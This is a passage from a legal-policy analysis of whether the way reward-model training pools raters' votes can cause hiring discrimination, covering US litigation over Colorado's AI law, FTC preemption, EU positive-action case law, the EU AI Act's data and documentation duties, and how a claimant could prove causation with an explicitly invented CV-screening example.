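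No court has ruled on any of this. Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked for a pause while legislators worked on a replacement. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that on 27 April, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung barred the state from investigating or penalising violations until 14 days after a decision on xAI's request for an injunction. On 14 May, Colorado replaced the Act with Senate Bill 26-189, which has no general duty of care and relies on existing discrimination law.

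The privacy group EPIC thinks the change may make some or all of xAI's claims moot (*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*). McDermott expects xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law as well (*Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*). LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports that the pause on enforcement covers both laws and that xAI has 28 days after the state finishes its rules to file a new motion. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended and that a hearing on the draft rules would follow on 26 October. So the new law may take effect on 1 January 2027 with the attorney general unable to enforce it for some time. The pause restrains only the state, so it would not obviously stop a rejected applicant from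 suing under Colorado's older discrimination statute.

### Whether training a reward model is speech

Paragraph 40 of xAI's complaint describes reward models directly. People, or reward models trained on their feedback, rank a system's answers under rubrics that the developer writes, and xAI says this "necessarily involves editorial decision-making". If a court agreed, the First Amendment could protect an aggregation rule even where discrimination law would otherwise reach it. The argument has four steps:

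1. Choices made in training, including how to rank answers, express the developer's views.
2. The answers that result are speech, which users have a right to receive.
3. A duty to prevent disparate impact makes the developer change those choices and answers because of their content.
4. The state must therefore show that its law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and it cannot.

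The first step is persuasive for some choices. A developer that tells raters to reward blunt answers on political questions is expressing a view about how to discuss politics. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media companies engage in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts under their own content standards. But it did not decide about feeds that simply give users whatever their behaviour suggests they want. Pooling every rater's vote equally is rather like such a feed. The more a developer insists that it only measured what people prefer, the less its aggregation rule looks like an editorial decision. (The reverse is awkward too. A developer that claims authorship of the ranking will struggle to blame the raters for it.)

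Few people would dispute that a chatbot's answer about history is speech in some sense. Its assessment of a CV also consists of words, but that alone does not give it full protection as speech. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Supreme Court gave a false credit report sent to five subscribers less protection than speech on public matters. An assistant's private advice to reject an applicant is more like that report than like a newspaper.

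The distinction between speech and conduct is a problem for the third step. The Supreme Court explained in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign and still regulate conduct rather than speech. In *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), the Court upheld an order that a newspaper stop arranging its job adverts in separate columns for men and women, even though the newspaper appealed to editorial judgement. xAI objects that Colorado singled out content about jobs, loans and housing, but employment discrimination laws are also limited to a particular subject.

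xAI has better support in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), which held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. That case concerned expression that the state agreed was the designer's own, made to order for a client. A duty that forced xAI to change how Grok discusses race with the public would be fairly close to it. Liability for an employer's decision to reject someone would not.

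On the final step, xAI undercuts any wider use of its argument by naming the Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act and Colorado's own discrimination statute as less restrictive alternatives that precisely target discriminatory conduct. It describes them as bans on intentional discrimination, but the first two also cover disparate impact. After praising these statutes in court, xAI would find it harder to argue that they violate its freedom of speech.

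xAI also sued over a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data, and that case gives an early sign of how judges may react to such claims. The trial court refused to block the law, and xAI has appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. A disclosure rule is easier to defend than a duty to change a model, so the ruling is only modest evidence about the Colorado case.

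### Executive Order 14365 and "truthful outputs"

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 Act as one that might force models to produce false results to avoid a differential impact on protected groups. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, to explain how federal law displaces state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

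The FTC (2026) published a proposed statement on 1 July that such a state law is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the agency regards hidden steering as likely to be deceptive, gives undisclosed "equity" goals as an example, and does not accept compliance with state law as a defence. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) says that even Colorado's narrower replacement law may be at risk on this view.

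"Truthful" has a clear meaning when a question has a known answer, but its meaning is much less clear for a reward model. If 58% of votes favour an assessment that penalises dialect, that figure describes the raters' opinions and does not make the assessment true. Reweighting the votes produces a different summary of opinion. An employer could give "truthful" a firmer meaning by checking scores against later job performance, but the original assistant would then have to pass the same check, which its developer never ran.

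An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, and the FTC's statement is only a proposal about how the agency reads its statute. The International Center for Law & Economics told the FTC that implied preemption fits that statute poorly. *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* (Miller and Whitford, 2026) reports that even some supporters of federal preemption worry about the effect on free speech. The proposal is also in tension with the government's decision to join a lawsuit in which xAI calls every developer's steering protected expression.

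Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* finds that a developer could satisfy both federal and state governments by prominently disclosing that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of users' expectations about accuracy. But if the developer weights votes by race, the disclosure that protects it from a charge of deception would also be key evidence in a disparate treatment claim. A developer that had only rewritten its guidelines would face much less legal risk from publishing them.

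### Positive action in the EU

EU law permits, but does not require, member states to adopt positive action, meaning measures that favour a disadvantaged group in order to bring about real equality. The leading cases concern sex and public employment, and their outcomes depend on whether a preference is automatic.

In *Kalanke* (1995), Bremen's parks department had to choose between a man and a woman with equal qualifications for a manager's post. City law gave priority to the woman because women were under-represented at that level. The EU Court of Justice held that EU law did not allow such an absolute and unconditional preference. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a German rule for promoting teachers that also favoured equally qualified women but made an exception when reasons specific to a male candidate justified choosing him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the court rejected a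 Swedish rule under which a university had appointed a woman as professor over a better-qualified man. Under these rulings, a preference may decide between equally qualified candidates after an objective assessment of each, but it may not override better qualifications.

These rules apply fairly directly to recruiting raters, because EU discrimination law covers access to self-employment as well as jobs. If national law permits it, a developer could prefer a Black applicant over an equally qualified white one for the last place on a rating team, provided it considered both individually. It could not reserve half of the places for Black applicants and reject better raters to fill them. *Badeck* (2000) allows slightly more. In that case, the Court of Justice accepted a German rule recommending, but not requiring, that women make up at least half of certain representative and supervisory bodies.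 A panel of raters somewhat resembles such a body because its members represent people outside it, but rating is also paid work.

The directives also allow an employer to require a characteristic, including ethnic origin, when the nature of the work makes it a genuine and determining requirement. The exception is narrow, and a developer relying on it would find it hard to explain why it needed raters of a certain origin rather than raters who know the dialect.

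Adjusting applicants' scores by ethnic origin would conflict with *Abrahamsson* whenever the adjustment ranked a weaker candidate above a stronger one. Weighting raters' votes gives no applicant an automatic preference, so a European court might well find no unequal treatment that needs justifying, though the Court of Justice has not considered the point. The developer would first need to know its raters' ethnic origin, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive information that companies may process only on specific grounds.

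## What the EU AI Act requires of training choices

The EU AI Act of 2024 takes its structure from EU product safety law, which governs toys and medical devices. A company must meet certain requirements before it sells a product, and an authority can act against a company that has not met them even if the product has hurt nobody. A discrimination claim, by contrast, starts from a disadvantage, such as a lost job or loan.

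The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, including those used for recruitment and credit scoring. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) cites a 2021 European Commission estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the Act's term for a developer that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name. These duties apply without anyone having to show that a vendor acted as an employer's agent or trace one person's rejection to a training run.

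The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but legislators have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A developer can therefore pool votes however it likes during development, although the authorities can object once it sells the resulting system.

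### What Article 10 says about data

Article 10 comes closest to regulating an aggregation rule. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, a provider that trains a high-risk system must use data sets that meet certain quality criteria, and must manage them in a way that suits the system's purpose. Its practices must cover:

- the relevant design choices
- how it collected the data and where they came from
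- preparation steps such as annotation, labelling, cleaning and aggregation
- its assumptions, especially about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent"
- whether it has enough suitable data, and how to fill any gaps
- an examination for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law"
- appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases

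The data sets must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must take account of the place and setting where people will use the system. A pool of raters like OpenAI's for InstructGPT, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, might be a poor fit for an assistant that screens CVs in Dublin.

Article 10 doesn't mention reward models or raters. It covers the rule for aggregating raters' comparisons only if those comparisons count as training data and the rule is among the things a provider must manage.

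### Whether comparisons are training data

The Act defines training data as data used for training an AI system "through fitting its learnable parameters". A developer fits the reward model's parameters to the comparison votes, but the employer never receives the reward model. The vendor of the CV assistant could therefore argue that the votes trained a separate tool. On this reading, Article 10 covers the sample CVs, the assistant's own answers and the scores those answers received, because the assistant learned from them, but it does not cover the votes.

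This reading is too narrow. The vendor collected the votes only to train the assistant. Under Direct Preference Optimization, which skips the reward model, the same votes would plainly be training data. It would be odd if a developer could take them outside the law's scope by training a reward model first.

A fallback argument is that the votes are validation data, which the Act defines to include data for tuning a system's "learning process". That phrase loosely describes what the votes do, but the definition's example is preventing underfitting and overfitting, so it seems to be about technical adjustments rather than whose preferences the system learns.

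Constitutional AI is harder to classify because the written principles behind a judge model's verdicts are not a data set, although the verdicts themselves are, as human votes are. A regulator would have to treat the principles either as a design choice or as part of the labelling procedure.

### Design choice or data preparation

Article 10 lists "aggregation" among its data preparation steps, but the word may not cover combining raters' votes. In data management it usually means merging records, such as turning daily sales into monthly totals, and legislators were probably not thinking of votes. Some rules for combining votes still fit other steps on the list. Taking the majority verdict of three raters is labelling in the ordinary sense, and discarding every pair of responses on which the raters disagreed is cleaning.

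The difficult case is a developer that keeps every vote and combines them only when training the reward model, as OpenAI did with most of the InstructGPT comparisons. The data file then contains all the votes, and the aggregation rule is part of the training objective. A regulator would call the rule a design choice. The provider could reply that Article 10 is about data governance, so the "relevant" design choices are those about data sets, not the mathematics of training. Meding gives this argument some support, finding that the Act's non-discrimination rules concentrate on bias in data and tend to overlook design choices in algorithms.

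The item on assumptions is more useful to the regulator. The Bradley-Terry formula uses a single score for everybody, which is an assumption about what the data represent, whether the developer applies the formula in a spreadsheet or in a loss function. A provider could hardly explain that assumption without saying how it pools the votes.

### Representative, complete and free of errors

The quality criteria may not protect a minority among the raters, because the majority can outvote it even in a representative pool. In the invented example, Black people make up 20% of both the raters and the applicants, yet the assistant still advances Black applicants at a much lower rate.

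It is unclear whether the requirement that data be "sufficiently representative" applies to raters. Article 10 refers to the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, which here means applicants. A vendor could therefore collect sample CVs from all over Europe, hire all its raters in a single town and claim to comply. The better reading covers both applicants and raters, because the raters' votes are part of the data. But the Act does not define "sufficiently", and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that the judgement is left to providers until standards or guidelines give more detail.

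The requirement to remove errors could even widen the reward gap. A developer that regards dissent as error may keep only unanimous verdicts, which had that effect in the earlier example. But this would also discard most of the comparisons, and the same sentence of Article 10 requires data to be as complete as possible.

### Bias without a definition

The core of Article 10 is the duty to examine data for bias, but the Act never defines bias. Meding instead relies on the Commission's 2021 description of it as systematic and repeatable errors that create unfair outcomes. He also notes how little researchers agree. One well-known survey sorts biases into 21 categories, while Barocas and Selbst use five. Under the Commission's description, the vendor could deny any error because its reward model accurately predicts the pooled votes.

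*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (November 2026) finds that neither the AI Act nor its 2026 amendments specify how to measure bias. That leaves the choice of metrics to providers, standards bodies and, ultimately, non-discrimination law.

The same paper cites Friedman and Nissenbaum's older division of bias, which is more useful here. Pre-existing bias comes from society, technical bias comes from design, and emergent bias appears only in use. In the CV example, some raters' dislike of a dialect is pre-existing bias, and letting their votes outweigh everyone else's is technical bias. Emergent bias would arise if recruiters stopped reading the CVs that the assistant marks down. An examination of the data could reveal the raters' dislike of the dialect, but it might miss the effect of the aggregation rule, because the file of votes is the same whether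 the developer pools them or gives each group equal weight.

Under Article 10, the rule for combining raters' votes may matter more as a possible remedy for bias than as a suspected cause. A provider that finds a bias likely to lead to unlawful discrimination must take appropriate measures against it, such as combining the votes differently or rewriting the raters' guidelines. A provider that found such a bias and kept pooling the votes as before would have to explain why doing nothing was appropriate, or point to something else it did.

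The Act also doesn't specify how thoroughly a provider must look for bias. In *Implications of the AI Act for Non-Discrimination Law and Algorithmic Fairness*, Deck, Müller and colleagues (2024) ask what evidence would show sufficient effort, and point out that standard statistical tests vary in how often they miss a real disparity. In an example with 1,800 male and 200 female applicants, the test was 6 percentage points less likely to miss the disparity when an employer accepted 780 people than when it accepted 980, although the disparity was the same in both cases.

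Sample size can matter much more than that. Suppose the vendor tests the assistant on 125 CVs, 100 from white applicants and 25 from Black applicants, and the true rates are 40% and 24%. The usual significance test at the 5% level would miss the disparity about 70% of the time. With 625 CVs in the same proportions, the test would miss it about 7% of the time. A vendor could run the smaller test, find nothing significant and write in good faith that it had examined its system for bias.

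### What the developer has to write down

Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and Annex IV lists what it must contain. Annex XI has a similar list for providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks and be built into many systems. The table compares the two annexes, as published by the European Commission (*Annex IV*) and artificialintelligenceact.eu (*Annex XI*), on the points that matter for a reward model.

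| Subject | High-risk system (Annex IV) | General-purpose model (Annex XI) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Key choices, with reasons and assumptions, including those about groups of people | Key choices, with reasons and assumptions |
| Goal | What the system is designed to optimise for | What the model is designed to optimise for |
| Data | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning | Origin, selection, curation and number of data points |
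| Bias | Metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts, with signed test reports | Methods to detect identifiable biases, where applicable |
| Accuracy | Results for specific groups as well as overall | No separate entry for groups |
| Alignment and fine-tuning | Part of the methods and steps of development | A separate entry only for models with systemic risk |

The entry on optimisation fits a reward model well. An accurate entry for the CV assistant would say that it maximises a score fitted to contractors' votes, with every vote counting equally, rather than that it produces "accurate and helpful assessments", which is what the vendor hopes for. Under Annex IV, the vendor would also have to describe how raters labelled the pairs, how it dealt with disagreement if it cleaned the data, and any existing third-party model or tool it used.

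The lists do not expressly require several records that a claimant would want, including who cast each vote, the raters' demographics and the other aggregation rules that the developer tried. Providers must record only the trade-offs they made to comply with the Act's technical requirements.

A vendor can also meet the documentation duty without making a good choice. It could record that it counted every vote equally because this was the simplest method, and that entry would be complete. Any duty to choose better has to come from elsewhere in the Act. Article 10 requires measures against bias, and Article 9 requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Both articles leave the provider a lot of discretion, and neither specifies how large a gap between groups is too large.

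The record is still of some use because a developer that has to justify its aggregation rule may realize it has no reason for choosing it. If the developer does write down a reason, a regulator can later compare that reason with the test results.

### Who may read it

Few people will see the documentation. National market surveillance authorities may demand it, but they do not approve recruitment systems in advance. The provider of a CV-screening tool assesses its own compliance. Among the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor. The employer gets instructions for use, and the applicant gets none of the technical file. (An equality body may be able to obtain it under Article 77.)

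Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has exclusive authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can order the company to explain the system and to retain data and documents, and can fine it for refusing. The power to order retention could be valuable for reward models, since nobody can aggregate the votes under a different rule once the developer has deleted them.

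The European Commission's *Article 53* entitles the AI Office and national authorities to the model's Annex XI documentation on request, subject to confidentiality. Companies that build on the model get a separate package. The list in Prighter's *Annex XII* includes the model's intended tasks, usage policies and release date, but omits Annex XI's entries on key design choices and the goal of optimisation. Article 53 also requires the package to give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limits. A hiring-software company could argue that this includes a known tendency to mark down dialect, but probably not the vote-counting behind it.

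### Systems that keep learning

Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

Suppose the vendor updates its reward model every week from recruiters' reactions to the assistant's assessments. Recruiters mostly see the applicants whom the assistant ranks highly, so they rarely get to correct its low assessments of the others. Each update would count the lack of corrections as agreement. Article 15 addresses this kind of feedback loop, and the vendor might have to show recruiters a random sample of low-ranked CVs or give less weight to reactions that the ranking has influenced.

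Ordinary training against a reward model is also a loop, but it happens before release. Meding stresses that Article 15(4) applies only if learning continues after release. A vendor that releases a fixed version each year and trains the next one on recruiters' reactions could argue that neither version learns in use. The bias examination in Article 10 would still cover the next version's training data, and the Act calls for special care where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

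### A tool built for ranking CVs

Articles 9, 10, 11 and 15 will all clearly apply to the vendor's assistant, because Annex III lists systems for recruiting or selecting people and the vendor is the provider. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but not systems that profile people, and scoring someone's suitability for a job from a CV is profiling. An employer that trains an assistant for its own use is also a provider. The Act also applies to vendors outside the EU if they sell the system there or if someone uses its output there.

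A company that supplies only the reward model, or only the votes, is not the provider of the assistant, but the European Commission's *Article 25* requires suppliers of models, tools, services and components to agree in writing with the provider on the information and help the provider needs. The 2026 amendments made a breach punishable under Article 99 by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. This duty extends further up the supply chain than any of the US agency rulings.

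Article 25 exempts suppliers that publish their tools under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. A vendor may well use a public reward model, as Rufus-Air's developers did. If the model's developers never released the votes used to train it, the vendor cannot check those votes for bias, and nobody is obliged to help. The vendor could test the reward model's scores instead, which would probably be more informative, but Article 10 applies to data sets.

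### A general model inside a hiring tool

When one company makes a general model and another uses it to screen applicants, the first company chose the aggregation rule but the second has the high-risk duties. If a customer gives a finished chatbot a high-risk purpose, the customer becomes the provider under Article 25, and the chatbot's maker stops being the provider of that specific system. A company that builds recruitment software around a model is the provider of its own system. Meding notes that the line between a model and a system remains legally unresolved.

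The new provider may not have to examine the model maker's votes. Under Article 10(6), the data rules apply only to testing data for systems developed without "techniques involving the training of AI models". A customer that only writes instructions for an existing chatbot has trained nothing, so it could argue that the rules cover only its test CVs. A regulator could answer that someone did train the model inside the system, and that Article 10 applies regardless of who did. That answer fits the Act's purpose better, but it would require the customer to vouch for data that it cannot see. If the customer's reading prevails, Article 10 does not cover the votes used to train a general model.

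The original maker of a repurposed system must cooperate with the new provider. The 2026 amendments specify that this includes sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. But the duty doesn't apply if the maker has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the usage policy would probably be enough to do that.

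Even with that sentence, the exception covers only the paragraph on repurposed systems, so a maker that supplies a model for a high-risk product must still make the written agreement described above. It must also give downstream companies the information that Article 53 requires because, according to Recital 101, they need to understand the model well to meet their own obligations. The maker could reply that it never supplied its model for recruitment, which would be fairly convincing if the customer broke the usage policy.

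### A general chatbot and systemic risk

A chatbot that helps people write letters or plan holidays is not high-risk, even if its answers are worse for some groups. The Act requires some transparency, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that, beyond that, the Act only encourages companies to follow the high-risk requirements. Article 10 does not apply, so the developer has no duty under the Act to examine its raters' votes for bias.

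The maker of the model inside the chatbot may have further duties. Article 53's documentation rules have covered new general-purpose models since August 2025, with an exception for open-source ones. Article 55 also requires makers of the most powerful models, those with systemic risk, to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

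Discrimination could qualify as a systemic risk. The definition covers large-scale negative effects on fundamental rights, provided they are specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) notes that recital 110 of the Act lists "harmful bias and discrimination" as an example, but expresses doubt that a model that slants the text people write with it would qualify. A modest difference in how well a chatbot serves dialect speakers seems even less likely to qualify. A large disparity in a model that thousands of employers rely on would be a much stronger candidate, because every tool built on the model could reproduce it.

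The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply, gives discrimination a low priority. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code mentions non-discrimination among the matters to consider. A company that considered discrimination and decided the risk was not systemic would not have to do anything about its aggregation rule.

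The code is voluntary. The amendments removed the Commission's power to approve it by an implementing act, noting that such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of compliance.

### Postponed duties and late standards

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and set new dates for the high-risk duties. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

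Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A vendor could launch its CV assistant in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged to private employers for years, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

This exemption gives vendors a reason to leave a disparity in an old system uncorrected. Retraining the assistant with different weights for the votes might well count as a significant design change, and the vendor would then have to meet every high-risk requirement. It could avoid those requirements by leaving the system as it is, but it could still face discrimination claims through its customers, which gives it some reason to act.

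Legislators postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in 2023 to write harmonised standards for the Act, and renewed the request in 2025. Their plans include separate standards on managing bias and on the quality of data sets. Once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. In July 2026 the new regulation still described preparation of the standards as delayed, and its recitals call on the Commission to have them and other guidance ready in time.

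Until then, a provider has to devise its own method and describe it in detail in the Annex IV file. A good standard could settle many questions about reward models, such as whether to report results for each group of raters and how to treat disagreement. Meding doubts that standards can do everything people hope for. If the Act requires tests on input data, a standards committee cannot simply add a duty to test outputs, and companies that meet every requirement in a standard may get a false sense of safety.

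### Using sensitive data to correct bias

To weight votes by ethnic origin, or even to check how each group voted, a developer needs what EU data protection law calls special categories of data, which also include religion, health and sexual orientation. (Sex and age are not on the list, so a developer can process them under the ordinary rules.)

The new Article 4a permits the use of special categories of personal data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. It replaces Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk systems, and extends the permission to companies that deploy those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, including general chatbots. They do not have to wait until December 2027 to use it. For everyone except providers of high-risk systems, the permission expressly creates no duty to look for bias.

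The safeguards are strict, and several fit the way developers train reward models rather badly:

- **Other data must not be enough.** If a short test of whether raters understand a dialect would do the job, the developer may not record their race.
- **No other party may receive or access the data.** Developers often hire raters through a specialist firm. Unless that firm counts as part of the developer's own operation, it may be unable to hand over what it knows about them.
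- **The developer must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends.** It might then be unable to repeat the comparison for its next model, or to show a court how each group voted.
- **The developer must protect the data and record why it needed them.** This includes pseudonyms, limits on reuse, and strict control of who has access.

Article 4a solves the data protection problem by permitting developers to look at raters' ethnic origin, but it does not make every use of that data lawful under discrimination law. A developer that used the data to reserve half of its rating jobs for one group, for example, would still have to satisfy the Court of Justice's rulings on positive action. In *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations*, Ruohonen (2024) worked through several scenarios and concluded that companies can lawfully correct discriminatory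 bias under EU rules, though some scenarios led to violations.

### How the Act fits with discrimination law

Deck and colleagues think the Act could connect discrimination law with technical work on fairness. Discrimination law is applied to individual cases after the fact, and victims often cannot tell that an AI system has treated them unfairly. Computer scientists have designed many ways to make systems fairer in advance, but nobody has to use them. The Act moves responsibility to the design stage and makes it enforceable. Its main weakness, they say, is that it has no clear standard of its own for when unequal treatment is unlawful and leaves that to existing law.

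Later writers have mostly been more reserved. Kgomosotho (2025), in *Analysing the EU Ai Act’s Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination*, argues that because the Act regulates bias instead of discrimination, it can support non-discrimination law but not replace it. Meding describes a rough division in which the Act mainly covers the inputs to high-risk systems and discrimination law covers their outputs.

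Meding also raises the possibility that the Act is a *lex specialis*, a specific law that prevails over general ones on the points it covers. A developer might argue in its defence that its data met Article 10 and that discrimination law imposes no further requirements on training. That defence would be hard to win with, because Article 10 relies on discrimination law to determine which biases matter. The defence would not help an employer sued by rejected applicants, because their claim concerns the system's output.

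This reliance on discrimination law is less of a weakness for the aggregation rule than it seems. Under the directives, a claimant who challenges the rule must persuade a court that the rule itself disadvantages applicants. A regulator applying Article 10 does not need to show this, because the likely discrimination can be the employer's use of the assistant, which discrimination law covers without much difficulty. The provider must then examine its data for biases likely to lead to that discrimination and take appropriate measures, even if no court would treat the rule as a practice in its own right.

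The Act gives the applicant herself much less help. It has no equivalent of a discrimination claim, and any fine goes to public funds. She can complain to an authority and, under Article 86, ask the employer to explain the assistant's role in its decision, but she has to rely on national discrimination law for compensation.

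## Proving that a training choice caused the harm

To win compensation, the rejected applicant must prove different things depending on whom she blames. If she complains only about the employer's use of the CV assistant, the gap between 40% and 24% is good initial evidence. If she blames the developer's aggregation rule, she must also show that counting every vote equally caused Black applicants to lose places, even though someone at another company chose that rule perhaps a year before she applied.

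### From the votes to the rejection

Her explanation has four links, and a defendant has to break only one of them.

| Link | What she must show | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes to reward model | Pooling the votes made the scores favour assessments that mark down dialect | The reward model took this preference from the language model it started as |
| Reward model to assistant | Training on those scores made the assistant mark down dialect | The assistant already did so after pretraining |
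| Assistant to screening tool | The tool marks down dialect as the employer runs it | The employer's instructions or cut-off caused the disparity |
| Screening tool to decision | The employer acted on the tool's output | A recruiter would have rejected her anyway |

A defendant would probably start by blaming pretraining, when a language model learns from huge amounts of text before anyone rates its answers. In the "dialect tax" study, Elle found that a problem written in dialect and the same problem in standard English changed a model's parameters less similarly than two unrelated standard English documents did. Elle also made nine models read text letter by letter, to test whether the usual way of splitting words into pieces caused their lower accuracy on dialect. The accuracy gap widened for five models and narrowed for four. Elle concluded that the bias builds up at every step rather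 than coming from any single one.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar result. The study swapped the later training data between models to test which stage of training had more influence on their cognitive biases, the errors of judgement that psychologists study in people. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only the later data. The study did not measure disparities between groups.

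Neither finding defeats the claim, though a defendant would quote both. The US Supreme Court observed in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a disparate treatment case, that an event often has several causes without which it would not have happened. Pretraining can account for part of a disparity and the aggregation rule for another part.

An employer's choices can also cause the harm. If the employer told the assistant to penalise informal English, the assistant might reject the same people however the developer had combined the votes.

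Human review usually weakens the causal link between the assistant's output and the interview decision but doesn't remove it. Suppose the assistant only recommends applicants, and recruiters interview 90% of those it recommends and 5% of the others. They then interview 39% of white applicants and 25.4% of Black applicants, so the gap shrinks from 16 percentage points in recommendations to 13.6 in interviews. If they interview 60% of those it recommends and 20% of the others, the gap falls to 6.4 points. It disappears only if the recruiters ignore the assistant and have no bias of their own. The employer's records should show how closely the recruiters followed the recommendations.

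### Retraining with one change

The strongest proof would be an experiment. An expert would take the model as it was before preference training, the stage that uses the raters' votes, and train two copies on the same votes. Training would weight every vote equally for one copy and every group of raters equally for the other. The expert would then run the same CVs through the original model and both copies, using the employer's real instructions and cut-off. The figures below are invented, like the rest of the example.

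| Version | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 195 of 500 (39%) | 42 of 125 (33.6%) | 0.86 |
| Every vote pooled | 200 of 500 (40%) | 30 of 125 (24%) | 0.60 |
| Equal weight for each group | 195 of 500 (39%) | 45 of 125 (36%) | 0.92 |

Before preference training, the gap is 5.4 percentage points. That is only 1.1 standard deviations, and the ratio passes the four-fifths rule, so the applicant might not have had a case based on pretraining alone. After preference training, the gap is 16 points with pooled votes and 3 with equal weights. Both versions use the same votes and starting model, so the choice between pooling and equal weighting accounts for the 13-point difference.

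The size of the effect depends on what pooling is compared with. Compared with the model before preference training, the pooled version adds 10.6 points, but that figure also includes the effect of training on these raters at all. A developer might prefer to compare pooling with a majority vote of three raters, which favoured style X even more strongly in the earlier example and so makes pooling look fairer. The applicant therefore has to say which rule the developer should have used, much as she would when proposing a less discriminatory alternative.

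The two retrained versions must differ only in the rule, so the expert has to keep the training prompts, the drift penalty and the number of steps the same. The pooled version advances 230 people and the equal-weight version 240, so a sceptic could attribute some of the improvement to the ten extra places. Repeating the comparison with exactly 230 places for each version would address that objection.

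Even a perfect experiment would not show that the rule harmed this particular applicant. The pooled version rejected 95 Black applicants, and 80 of them would also have failed under equal weights, assuming that equal weights would reject nobody the pooled version passed. On these averages, the chance that the rule caused her rejection is 15 in 95, or about 16%. Civil courts usually require proof that causation is more likely than not. She could get better evidence by having the expert run her own CV through both versions.

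### Why one run is not enough

Two training runs with the same data and the same rule can produce different gaps between groups, because training involves chance. *Your fairness may vary* found this for toxicity classifiers when only the random seed changed. An expert who trains each version only once could mistake random variation for the effect of the rule.

A standard formula gives the number of runs that each rule needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

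$$n = 15.7 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gap across runs, and d is the difference the expert hopes to detect. Suppose σ is 6 percentage points. To detect a difference of 13 points, the expert needs four runs per rule, or eight in total. To detect a difference of 5 points, the expert needs 23 runs per rule. With one run per rule, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the two gaps differed by more than 16.6 points. The formula also treats σ as known, but the expert can estimate it only roughly from a handful of runs.

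Real values of σ vary widely. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) estimated the number of runs needed to compare speech models. On one measure of disparity, detecting the same difference would take five runs per model for ethnicity and 94 for accent, which the paper describes as "more than anyone will train". With 960 hours of training data instead of 460, the estimate for ethnicity fell from five runs to one. All these estimates are based on six training runs, and the paper treats them as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

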